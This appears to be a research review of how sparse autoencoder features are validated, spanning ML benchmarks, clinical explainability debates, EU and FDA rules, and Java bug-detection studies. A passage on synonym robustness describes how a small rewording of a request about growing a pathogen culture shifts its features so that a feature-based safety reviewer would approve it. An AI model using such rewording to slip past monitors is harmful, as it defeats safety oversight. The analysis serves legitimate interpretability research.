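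Geneticists who link a DNA variant to a disease are expected to find the link again in an independent group of people. They adopted this rule because testing hundreds of thousands of variants at once produces many convincing flukes. Searching 16,000 SAE features for one that tracks a disease creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

For claims about how a molecule behaves, biologists want an experiment on the molecule. Clinical genetics has a written scale that reflects this preference. Under the 2015 rules of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics for deciding whether a variant causes disease, agreement among computer predictions counted only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade, while a well-established laboratory test showing damage counted as "strong". Later work has let some carefully calibrated prediction tools count for more. Reviewers in the other fields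 have no such scale for weighing a computer's output against a laboratory result.

### One claim before four sets of reviewers

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a language model and claims that one of its features detects unsafe prescriptions. The team tested the feature on 1,000 prescriptions from a single hospital, 500 of which pharmacists had judged unsafe. The feature is active on 400 of the unsafe prescriptions and 100 of the safe ones, so its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.80. When the team steers the model with the feature, the model adds a safety warning to its answer.

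| Reviewers | Would demand | Would probably not think to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A supervised probe as a baseline, error bars, results on a second model, probably a random control for the steering | How common unsafe prescriptions are in practice, whether the pharmacists agreed with each other |
| Software engineering | A comparison with the hospital's existing prescription checker, code that runs, a list of threats to validity | The SAE's reconstruction error, whether the feature reappears in a retrained SAE |
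| Medicine | Ethics approval, confidence intervals, details of the patients and pharmacists, data from a second hospital | SAE quality, a random control for the steering, whether the feature's name fits |
| Biology | Agreement with a curated database of drug interactions, a second cohort, experimental evidence that the flagged combinations are harmful | Whether the model uses the feature at all, whether a keyword search would do as well |

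These are guesses about typical reviewers, and a medical journal can send a paper to someone who trains SAEs. The gaps still matter because each group misses large errors.

Half of the prescriptions in the test set are unsafe, a far higher share than in a real hospital. If the true figure is 2%, then among 10,000 prescriptions the feature would catch 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and raise 1,960 false alarms. Precision would fall to 0.08 and F1 to 0.14. Machine learning reviewers often see balanced test sets and might well accept this one. Medical reviewers are more likely to catch the problem, because they expect authors to explain where the participants came from and how the sample resembles the people who will use the model. A confidence interval would not help, because it does not reflect the hospital's real mix of prescriptions. The 95% interval for the feature's recall looks reassuringly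 narrow, at about 0.76 to 0.83.

The steering result could mislead the medical reviewers just as badly. If steering with random features produced warnings equally often, the demonstration would show only that disturbing this model makes it cautious. A pharmacologist used to requiring placebo groups would quickly see the problem if someone pointed it out, but nothing in TRIPOD+AI or TRIPOD-LLM would prompt reviewers to check for it.

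### The medical dispute over explanation and validation

Medical researchers disagree about whether understanding how a model works should matter when deciding whether to use it. The debate began over older methods that explain a trained model's output, such as heatmaps of the pixels in a scan that most affected the result, but most of the arguments also apply to SAE features.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) examine how current explainability methods fail when a clinician uses them to make a decision about one patient. They recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. All three later helped write TRIPOD+AI.

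In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) summarise a broader argument by the philosopher Alex London. London argues that accuracy should come before explanation because medicine often lacks good causal models and relies on tested associations instead. The history of medicine supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

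There is also direct evidence that explanations can persuade people for no good reason. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) collects much of it, though it defends such explanations. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models, much as SAEs do on random networks. In another, people placed about as much trust in explanations that gave no real information as in genuine ones.

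In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that models should be tested thoroughly whether or not they also need to be explained, so nobody has to choose between the two. Their best argument is that explanations are useful before a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, and most trials of new drugs fail. If developers can look inside a model and see that it relies on something clinically absurd, they can discard it before it reaches a patient.

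In a pneumonia study from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, and one model with readable rules had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. People who put validation first can correctly answer that the model was accurate about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested. But researchers could find the problem by reading the rule, whereas testing the decision on patients could have killed some of them.

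The two sides also differ over whether an explanation can be checked for one patient. Cinà and colleagues largely concede that it can't be for images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the clinician can't tell whether the model detected the kidney or something else in the same place. They think health records are different, because a clinician who learns that a prediction depended on glucose and body mass index can judge whether that makes sense. Labelled SAE features could in principle solve the problem for images by identifying what the model detected, but the clinician would have to trust the labels, and a wrong label might be worse than an unlabelled heatmap.

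Hatherley and colleagues argue, more modestly, that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning, just as a specialist's account of a diagnosis may not match the thinking that led to it. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output came with a heatmap than when it came alone. As defenders of explanation would hope, radiologists who saw the heatmap were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

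Other experiments are less encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations produced no significant further gain (P = 0.34). The explanations did raise trust and confidence, and critics worry about explanations that increase trust without increasing accuracy.

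Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) also tested written explanations, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked unaided, and others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

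Their own figures make that doubtful. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. The reasoning prompt also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%, which is one more case out of 20. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, this analysis used fewer cases, and a separate regression that adjusted for correctness still favoured the reasoning format. The explanations may therefore have helped radiologists accept good advice, but there is little sign that they helped them reject bad advice.

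Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that models should not be asked to give users reasons at all, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer and makes the model look like an expert worth deferring to. Mechanistic interpretability partly avoids the first problem because it examines activations rather than the model's own account, but it still has the second, since a feature called "chest pain" also sounds like expert reasoning.

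Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger case on what justifies clinical use, because a hospital needs to know how often a system is wrong with patients like its own, and no explanation can supply that number. On what developers should do first, Cinà and colleagues are more convincing. None of the experiments described here gave clinicians SAE features, so they don't directly support the claim that such features help clinicians catch errors. Mattioli and Pelillo describe a further demand, from the philosophers Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, that medical explanations be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. Steering and patching can meet that standard only for claims about the network.

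### What the EU and the FDA require

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must make these systems transparent enough that hospitals can interpret the output and use it properly. They must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Their technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, main design choices and testing. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, describe the Act as technology-neutral because it does not prescribe a particular method of explanation, such as heatmaps. Providers could use SAE features to help meet these duties, but they do not have to.

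The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Meanwhile, medical software still has to satisfy the EU's existing device rules, which require clinical evidence.

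In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on the condition, among others, that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if it comes with a good explanation of its output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The FDA uses "basis" to mean things like the patient data used, the supporting medical evidence and a plain summary of how the algorithm works. A company would not have to show which activations produced a recommendation.

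For software that does count as a device, the FDA published nonbinding transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. They recommend telling users about a device's performance, its limitations and, when available, its logic. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies applying to sell AI devices describe the model and its data and report its performance in different patient groups. Barbosa and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no requirement for specific explanation methods in the FDA's framework either. Under both the EU and the US rules, a company may include an SAE analysis in its application, but neither set of rules includes criteria for officials to judge whether the features are real.

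## Benchmarks and control experiments in machine learning

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they cannot check an SAE's dictionary against them directly. Machine learning researchers instead score SAEs on tasks that a good dictionary should make easier, and they run controls in which a high score should be impossible. Since early 2025 the results have mostly been disappointing. These results matter to other fields because a hospital or software team that downloads a released SAE also gets its faults.

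### SAEBench and its audit

Developers of new SAE designs used to report mainly how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations and how few features it needs. An SAE with unlimited features could score perfectly on both measures by giving every activation its own feature, but it would explain nothing. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight metrics.

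| Metric | Test | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Swap in the SAE's version of an activation and measure how much worse the model predicts text | None of the five directly |
| Automated interpretability | A language model labels a feature, then uses the label to predict which passages activate it | Meaning |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe on only the one to five features that best separate a known concept | Readout |
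| Feature absorption | Look for unexplained gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that misses 5% of words starting with S | Meaning |
| RAVEL | Edit features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still expects people there to speak French | Cause |
| Unlearning | Suppress biology features and check that the model forgets hazardous biology and little else | Cause, usefulness |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove gender features from the input to a biased profession classifier and see whether the bias goes | Meaning |
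| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove one class's features and see whether only that class's probe gets worse | Meaning |

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) remove features and measure the effect on a separate classifier. They don't rerun the language model, so they can't provide causal evidence that the model uses those features.

Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good scores on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and finer features in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A newcomer who downloads the largest available SAE may therefore get features that more often fail to activate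 on inputs they should cover. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin, one of the benchmark's own authors, ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Most sparse probing scores barely changed, but one version of TPP, which averaged 0.094, varied so much that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them. Chanin also followed SAEs through training and found that some TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

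The last check used SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and built a perfect dictionary from the true features. On SCR, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which account for two of the Matryoshka design's five wins.

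Sparse probing held up best, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5, but a classifier built on SAE features can be nearly flawless even when the features themselves are substantially wrong. On the artificial data, probes using 16 features from almost any trained SAE detected whether a given true feature was active with accuracy above 0.99, yet the average match between the learned directions and the true ones ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. High probe accuracy therefore supports the claim that information can be read out from the features, but provides very little evidence about what the features mean.

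### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. They took 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o-mini then wrote texts that contained each concept, along with difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense. Most competing methods received 144 labelled examples per concept, while the ordinary SAE method received none and used the feature with the matching label.

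To test steering, the researchers had models answer everyday instructions while pushing them towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge but got a 0 for fluency would score zero overall.

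| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

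The two SAE rows differ in how the feature was chosen. Detection rose from 0.695 when the feature was chosen by its downloaded label to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose it using the labelled examples. The dictionary usually did have a feature that tracked the concept, but it was often not the one labelled with that concept. This weakens claims about what a feature means when they rely on downloaded labels. Even the better-chosen features did no better than counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, although the word counts may have benefited from GPT-4o-mini's characteristic wording.

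Choosing features this way did not improve steering. This result counts against the method's usefulness, since anyone who wants a model to discuss a known topic can ask it to. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, which illustrates the gap between reading information from a model and finding what causes its behavior. The toy probe described earlier showed a similar gap, because it got its answers from a number the network did not use.

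CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, produced a similar result on the narrower task of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, directions computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, and those computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so some of the gap may not be due to SAEs.

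### Ordinary probes against SAE probes

AxBench used synthetic texts and gave its SAEs one feature each. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs a more favourable test. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. The SAE probes could use the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

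To simulate a practitioner choosing among tools, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score if it does best on the validation data partly by luck.

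Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAEs help when data is poor, since a short list of meaningful features should leave a probe less room to learn spurious patterns. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and corrupted up to half of the labels. They also trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on altered versions, such as translations. SAE probes had no advantage on average in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the altered text.

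The labels did help explain one of the failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, one of them labeled as being about materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the feature that another language model ranked as most relevant, the probe's AUROC on the altered text rose by 0.024. The benefit was real but small, and it came from repairing a probe that was underperforming to begin with.

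These results weaken the claim that SAE features are useful for predicting something known in advance, though not in every case. A 2025 paper led by Jack Gallifant, who also led the TRIPOD-LLM guideline, reported that classifiers built on SAE features outperformed ordinary ones. The results are also not evidence against readout, since the SAE probes often worked.

Differences in baselines may explain part of the disagreement. SAE probes looked better when they could combine features from every token in a text, but much of the advantage disappeared once ordinary probes could combine tokens too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cautions that this can't explain all of it, because the two papers also differ in their data and classifiers. Still, an applied paper's comparison is unfair if its SAE probe can use a whole clinical note while its baseline can use only the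 last token.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The controls described so far test whether something simpler works as well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined whether SAEs would produce convincing features from an untrained network. They used research models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Alongside each trained model, they tested versions with random weights and a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise.

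Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked and predicted, from the label alone, whether the feature was active on those words. In the largest model tested, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. Only the noise control scored at roughly chance.

A random network still receives real text and treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "chest" and a labeller can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. Features from random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those features were becoming more abstract.

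A label can therefore be accurate without being evidence of anything the network learned. A high automated score supports only the narrowest claim about meaning, that the label predicts when the feature is active. It isn't enough to conclude that "the model understands chest pain". However, the gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models, and earlier work on chess found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare as words are. Proteins and tissue images may not behave like English either, and a biologist can check by training one more SAE on the same network with random weights.

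In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained SAE's features with random ones. According to Chanin, these baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The causal editing result makes this a broader problem than the one Heap and colleagues found. If editing with random features changes a model's behaviour as successfully as editing with learned ones, a successful edit is no evidence that training the SAE found the model's own variables.

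### Dictionaries that change when researchers retrain them

Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. If a paper names five average features, and each independently has a 30% chance of reappearing, the chance that all five survive retraining is about 0.2%. Published features are probably more stable than average, because they tend to be strong and easy to recognise, but few readers could confirm this without seeing the SAE retrained.

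Changing the dictionary's size causes a related problem. Leask and colleagues, also in 2025, inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a feature the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Many of the larger dictionary's features also break down into combinations of simpler ones, so it isn't just the smaller dictionary with extra entries. In their example, a feature for Einstein breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

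An SAE's settings can greatly affect how many true features it recovers, even on artificial data where those features are known. The October survey describes an experiment with 128 true features in which one common SAE design recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50.

A particular feature can still predict an outcome or change an output even if the dictionary it comes from isn't unique. But non-uniqueness weakens any claim that treats the dictionary as an inventory of the concepts in a model, especially a claim that a concept is absent. If an SAE for a medical model contains no feature for drug interactions, the model may still represent them, and a larger SAE or one trained with a different seed might find the feature.

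### Do the replies work?

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the critics tested SAEs on the wrong task. AxBench and the probing study both start from an already chosen concept, which puts an SAE at a disadvantage because its features hold less information than the activation they came from, while prompting uses the skill that chat models are trained for. They argue that an SAE's advantage is that it can list concepts nobody thought to look for.

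Their examples include finding which concepts in news headlines predict clicks, and which concepts a language model represents while doing addition. The headline example comes from a paper led by Movva, so it is partly the group's own work, but the design is sensible. A researcher can train an SAE on headlines, look for features that correlate with clicks, and test the hypothesis on new headlines. If the hypothesis is confirmed, it matters little whether training with a different random seed would have produced the same feature.

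This answers AxBench reasonably well, and it answers the main experiment of Kantamneni and colleagues, but not their whole paper. They also used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and mislabelled data, where the researcher does not know the concept beforehand. The SAEs seemed promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. Discovery needs baselines as much as detection does, and an obvious one is to show a language model the headlines and ask it for hypotheses.

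The reply also does not address the results on random networks and retraining, and it makes them more important for one kind of discovery. A hypothesis about headlines can be tested on a new sample of headlines, but a hypothesis about what a model represents during addition has no such outside check. If the SAE is the only evidence that a concept exists in the model, the claim depends on how stable the SAE is when retrained and how it performs against a random control.

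The other reply concerns steering. In 2025 Arad and colleagues argued that SAE features steer well if researchers select them by their effect on the model's output instead of by what activates them. The argument fits AxBench's results, in which the best features for detection were no better for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the idea as part of a larger procedure in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", discarded features with a weak effect on output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each.

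On several of the forums used, steering with the resulting features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. Surprisingly, most of the improvement remained even without selecting features by their effect on output.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used a different set of concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than it had in AxBench, probably because concepts like "baseball" are easier to work with than many of Neuronpedia's labels, so LoRA might well have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts that had a good matching feature, whereas in AxBench Wu and colleagues had to steer towards every concept in their sample. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues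 describe choosing it separately for each concept.

The experiment establishes that some SAE features have the effect their labels predict, which AxBench's low average could have led people to doubt. This supports a causal claim about a carefully chosen feature, but it does little to show that feature steering is useful. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge this. They call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and see its main value in research, as a way to test labels.

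### Synonyms and formal guarantees

A feature's label should also still apply when a sentence is reworded. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) rephrased sentences and counted how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same. In their opening example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen culture change to features about workplace culture after a small rewording. A safety reviewer who read only the features would block the original request and approve the reworded one.

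The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two lists as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. After an adversarial swap of one word for a synonym, the average index was 0.37 for the GPT-2 SAE and 0.78 for the Gemma 2 2B SAE. With lists of 20, that is about 11 shared features for GPT-2 and 17 to 18 for Gemma. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the lists shared about 5 features for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma. The largest drops in the paper, 73% and 95%, both come from the worst layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so they aren't evidence of a typical drop.

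Failed attacks can't prove that a feature is stable, because an untested synonym may still change it. Ladner and Althoff therefore tried to prove a limit on how far an SAE's output could differ from the activation it was meant to rebuild. For each word, they took the lists of numbers that represent its synonyms and included every possible blend of them. Software for verifying neural networks then calculated the limit across all the activations these inputs could produce. In GPT-2 the limit was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining the SAE to also lower this limit cut it by about 90%.

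Even then, they could prove survival for only two or three of the top 20 features. This is a guaranteed minimum, and a pessimistic one, since most blends of synonyms don't correspond to any sentence a person could type. The SAE may not be the main cause of the changes either. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the single-synonym tests, and features that describe the model accurately should change when its behavior does. So the paper is clearer evidence against using features as a safety alarm than against the accuracy of their labels.

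### What the 2026 survey asks for

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* tries to reconcile these results by recommending different evidence for different claims. For labels, the survey recommends much the same tests given earlier for claims about meaning, plus a check that each label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. For prediction, it recommends giving SAE probes and ordinary probes access to the same information.

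Causal claims require more than a random control. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs an activation exactly, so a researcher who edits a feature and replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE missed. Some of the resulting change in output may come from that loss. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change in the edited feature.

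The survey also describes a problem, which Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024, that this remedy doesn't fix. Suppose that one number in an activation tracks chest pain but doesn't affect later layers. A second number is always zero on ordinary text, but would affect later layers if it weren't. A sentence about chest pain gives (1, 0) and one about a knee gives (0, 0). A researcher patches from the chest pain sentence into the knee sentence along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The knee sentence's activation becomes (0.5, 0.5). The second number is no longer zero, so the output can change. This looks like proof that the direction carries information about chest pain to the output, but the network doesn't use that route on ordinary text, where the second number is always zero.

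Small choices in test design can affect results as much as the method does. In one study the survey covers, intervening on sentiment features raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. A team that tried only the first template would have reported a large improvement. Barez and colleagues write that the field's standards are still evolving, and applied researchers can't yet copy an agreed protocol from machine learning.

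The survey recommends starting with an ordinary probe to predict something known, and with directions taken straight from activations to control output. Researchers predicting whether code has a bug, or whether a drug causes a known reaction, would therefore start with a probe. The survey describes an SAE as more attractive when researchers need a reusable vocabulary for many questions or want to explore without a fixed target.

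## Predicting bugs, drug reactions and disease from internal features

On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, SAE features rarely gave better predictions than the activations they came from. Researchers in applied fields have still reported strong results with classifiers trained on SAE features, for tasks from finding bugs in Java to predicting Alzheimer's disease. They run a network on labelled examples, convert its activations into features, train a simple classifier on some of those features, and score it on held-out examples. Because they never change the network, a good score can support the claim that the label can be predicted from the features, and perhaps that the features are useful, but not that the features cause the network's behavior.

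### Buggy and patched Java functions

Melo and colleagues used three collections of Java bugs that pair each faulty function with its corrected version. They took 488 real bugs from Defects4J and 90 from GitBug-Java, a collection of fixes developers made in 2023. The other 162 are artificial bugs that researchers inserted into HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In one pair, a function builds the address of a database, and the faulty version adds a slash even when no database name follows. The two versions contain nearly the same words, so a classifier has to detect a small difference in logic.

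For each function, the researchers passed an activation from one layer of GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2B through a released SAE, which gave 24,576 feature values for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma. Using only the training pairs, they ranked the features by how much each differed, on average, between the buggy and patched versions. They then used the top-ranked features in a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each test function as buggy or not.

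The ranking averages *absolute* differences, so it ignores their direction. Suppose feature A is 1 unit stronger in every buggy version, while feature B is 3 units stronger in half of the buggy versions and 3 units weaker in the rest. Feature B ranks higher, although it indicates only that somebody edited the code, not which version has the bug. This flaw probably lowered the scores.

| Dataset | Bugs | Model | F1 | F1 for flagging every function |
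|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Defects4J | 488 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| HumanEval | 162 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A rule that flags every function as buggy has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of functions that are buggy, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Half of the functions in these datasets are buggy, so the rule's F1 is 0.667, the same as the HumanEval result.

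The HumanEval classifier may still have learned something. On balanced data, a classifier with an F1 of 0.67 could have an accuracy of 50%, if it flags every function, or as much as 75%, if it flags half of the buggy functions and none of the correct ones. Accuracy, which Melo and colleagues also plot, is the better guide here. Predicting failure every time would score even higher in Tahimic and Cheng's study of code correctness, with an F1 of 0.82, because their model fails about 70% of its problems.

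### How much the 0.89 can support

GitBug-Java has only 90 bugs, so a 20% test set holds about 18 pairs, or 36 functions. A classifier that misses two buggy functions and wrongly flags two patched ones would have an F1 of 0.89. The 95% confidence interval for 32 correct answers out of 36 runs from about 0.75 to 0.96, and the interval for F1 is about as wide. The result is probably better than the trivial rule, but it could easily be no better than the 0.76 on Defects4J. The Defects4J score is lower but better supported, because its test set has nearly 200 functions, which narrows the margin of error to about 0.06 either way.

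These intervals assume that the researchers chose the layer and the number of features without looking at the test scores. Melo and colleagues plot F1 for every layer at several feature counts, but they do not explain how they chose the combination behind each headline score. If a dozen layers each had a true accuracy of 0.80 and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 0.91 on average on 36 functions. Real layers make similar errors, so picking the best layer would inflate the score less, but it could still account for part of the 0.89.

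The paper describes a random 80/20 split without saying whether both versions of a function stayed on the same side. Its algorithm computes differences over training pairs, which suggests that they did. The README of Melo's GitHub repository, `rufimelo99/SAE-Java-Bug-Detection`, mentions a script that generates the training indices but does not settle the question. Splitting up the pairs would probably have hurt the classifier rather than helped it. If a buggy function is in the training set and its nearly identical patched version is in the test set, a classifier that relies on memory will label the patched version buggy.

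Overlap between projects is a more serious concern. All of Defects4J comes from 17 projects, so a random split almost certainly puts functions from the same project in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can learn patterns specific to that project. Melo and colleagues did train classifiers on one dataset and test them on another, which is a form of external validation, and they describe the results as reasonable, with some losses. However, they report the relative change in F1. A rule that flags every function as buggy would show no loss by that measure, because it scores 0.667 on every balanced dataset. A classifier that fell from 0.89 to 0.67 would show a 25% loss but score about the same as that rule. The actual F1 scores on the new datasets would be more informative.

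The study also lacks a baseline that trains a random forest or logistic regression on the raw activations. Without it, the scores may show that Gemma's activations contain some information about bugs, but not that the SAE helped to extract it. Melo and colleagues instead compared their method with classifiers that use weighted word counts and with three smaller language models that they fine-tuned for the task. On GitBug-Java, this meant training models of up to 345 million parameters on about 144 functions, so it is not surprising that these models did badly.

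Melo and colleagues acknowledge Heap and colleagues' result but did not repeat their own experiment on a network with random weights. The only other threat to validity they list is the cost of training SAEs. They omit the size of the test set, the shared projects and the choice of layer, which software engineering reviewers would all recognise as threats.

### Stricter tests of vulnerability detection

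A later version of rufimelo99's README summarises a follow-up preprint, *What Code LLMs Know*, with much less encouraging results. The preprint uses a new dataset of 2,493 pairs of vulnerable and secure code in 14 programming languages, and its main model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes distinguished types of vulnerability within the same language with median AUROCs between 0.877 and 0.992. Distinguishing vulnerable code from secure code was much harder. Probes on the last token's activation scored between 0.447 and 0.538, close to guessing, and probes on the average over all tokens reached only 0.600 to 0.647. More flexible classifiers did no better.

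The follow-up also explains how paired data can mislead. In 87–88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along an average "vulnerability direction" than the secure one, but classifying functions one at a time with the same direction gave an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. For example, if adding a safety check raises a feature by 1 unit in nearly every pair, while unrelated functions differ on that feature by 20 units, the feature can identify the safer version in a pair but is little use to a bug detector, which has only one version to judge.

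One feature that seemed to distinguish families of vulnerability was actually detecting the programming language. The two are easy to confuse because some weaknesses are much more common in certain languages. The earlier study avoided this problem by using only Java. The follow-up suggests that the earlier study's 0.89 is a poor guide to how well such a detector would work on other code. It doesn't refute that result, because the two studies used different models and datasets, and F1 and AUROC are not directly comparable.

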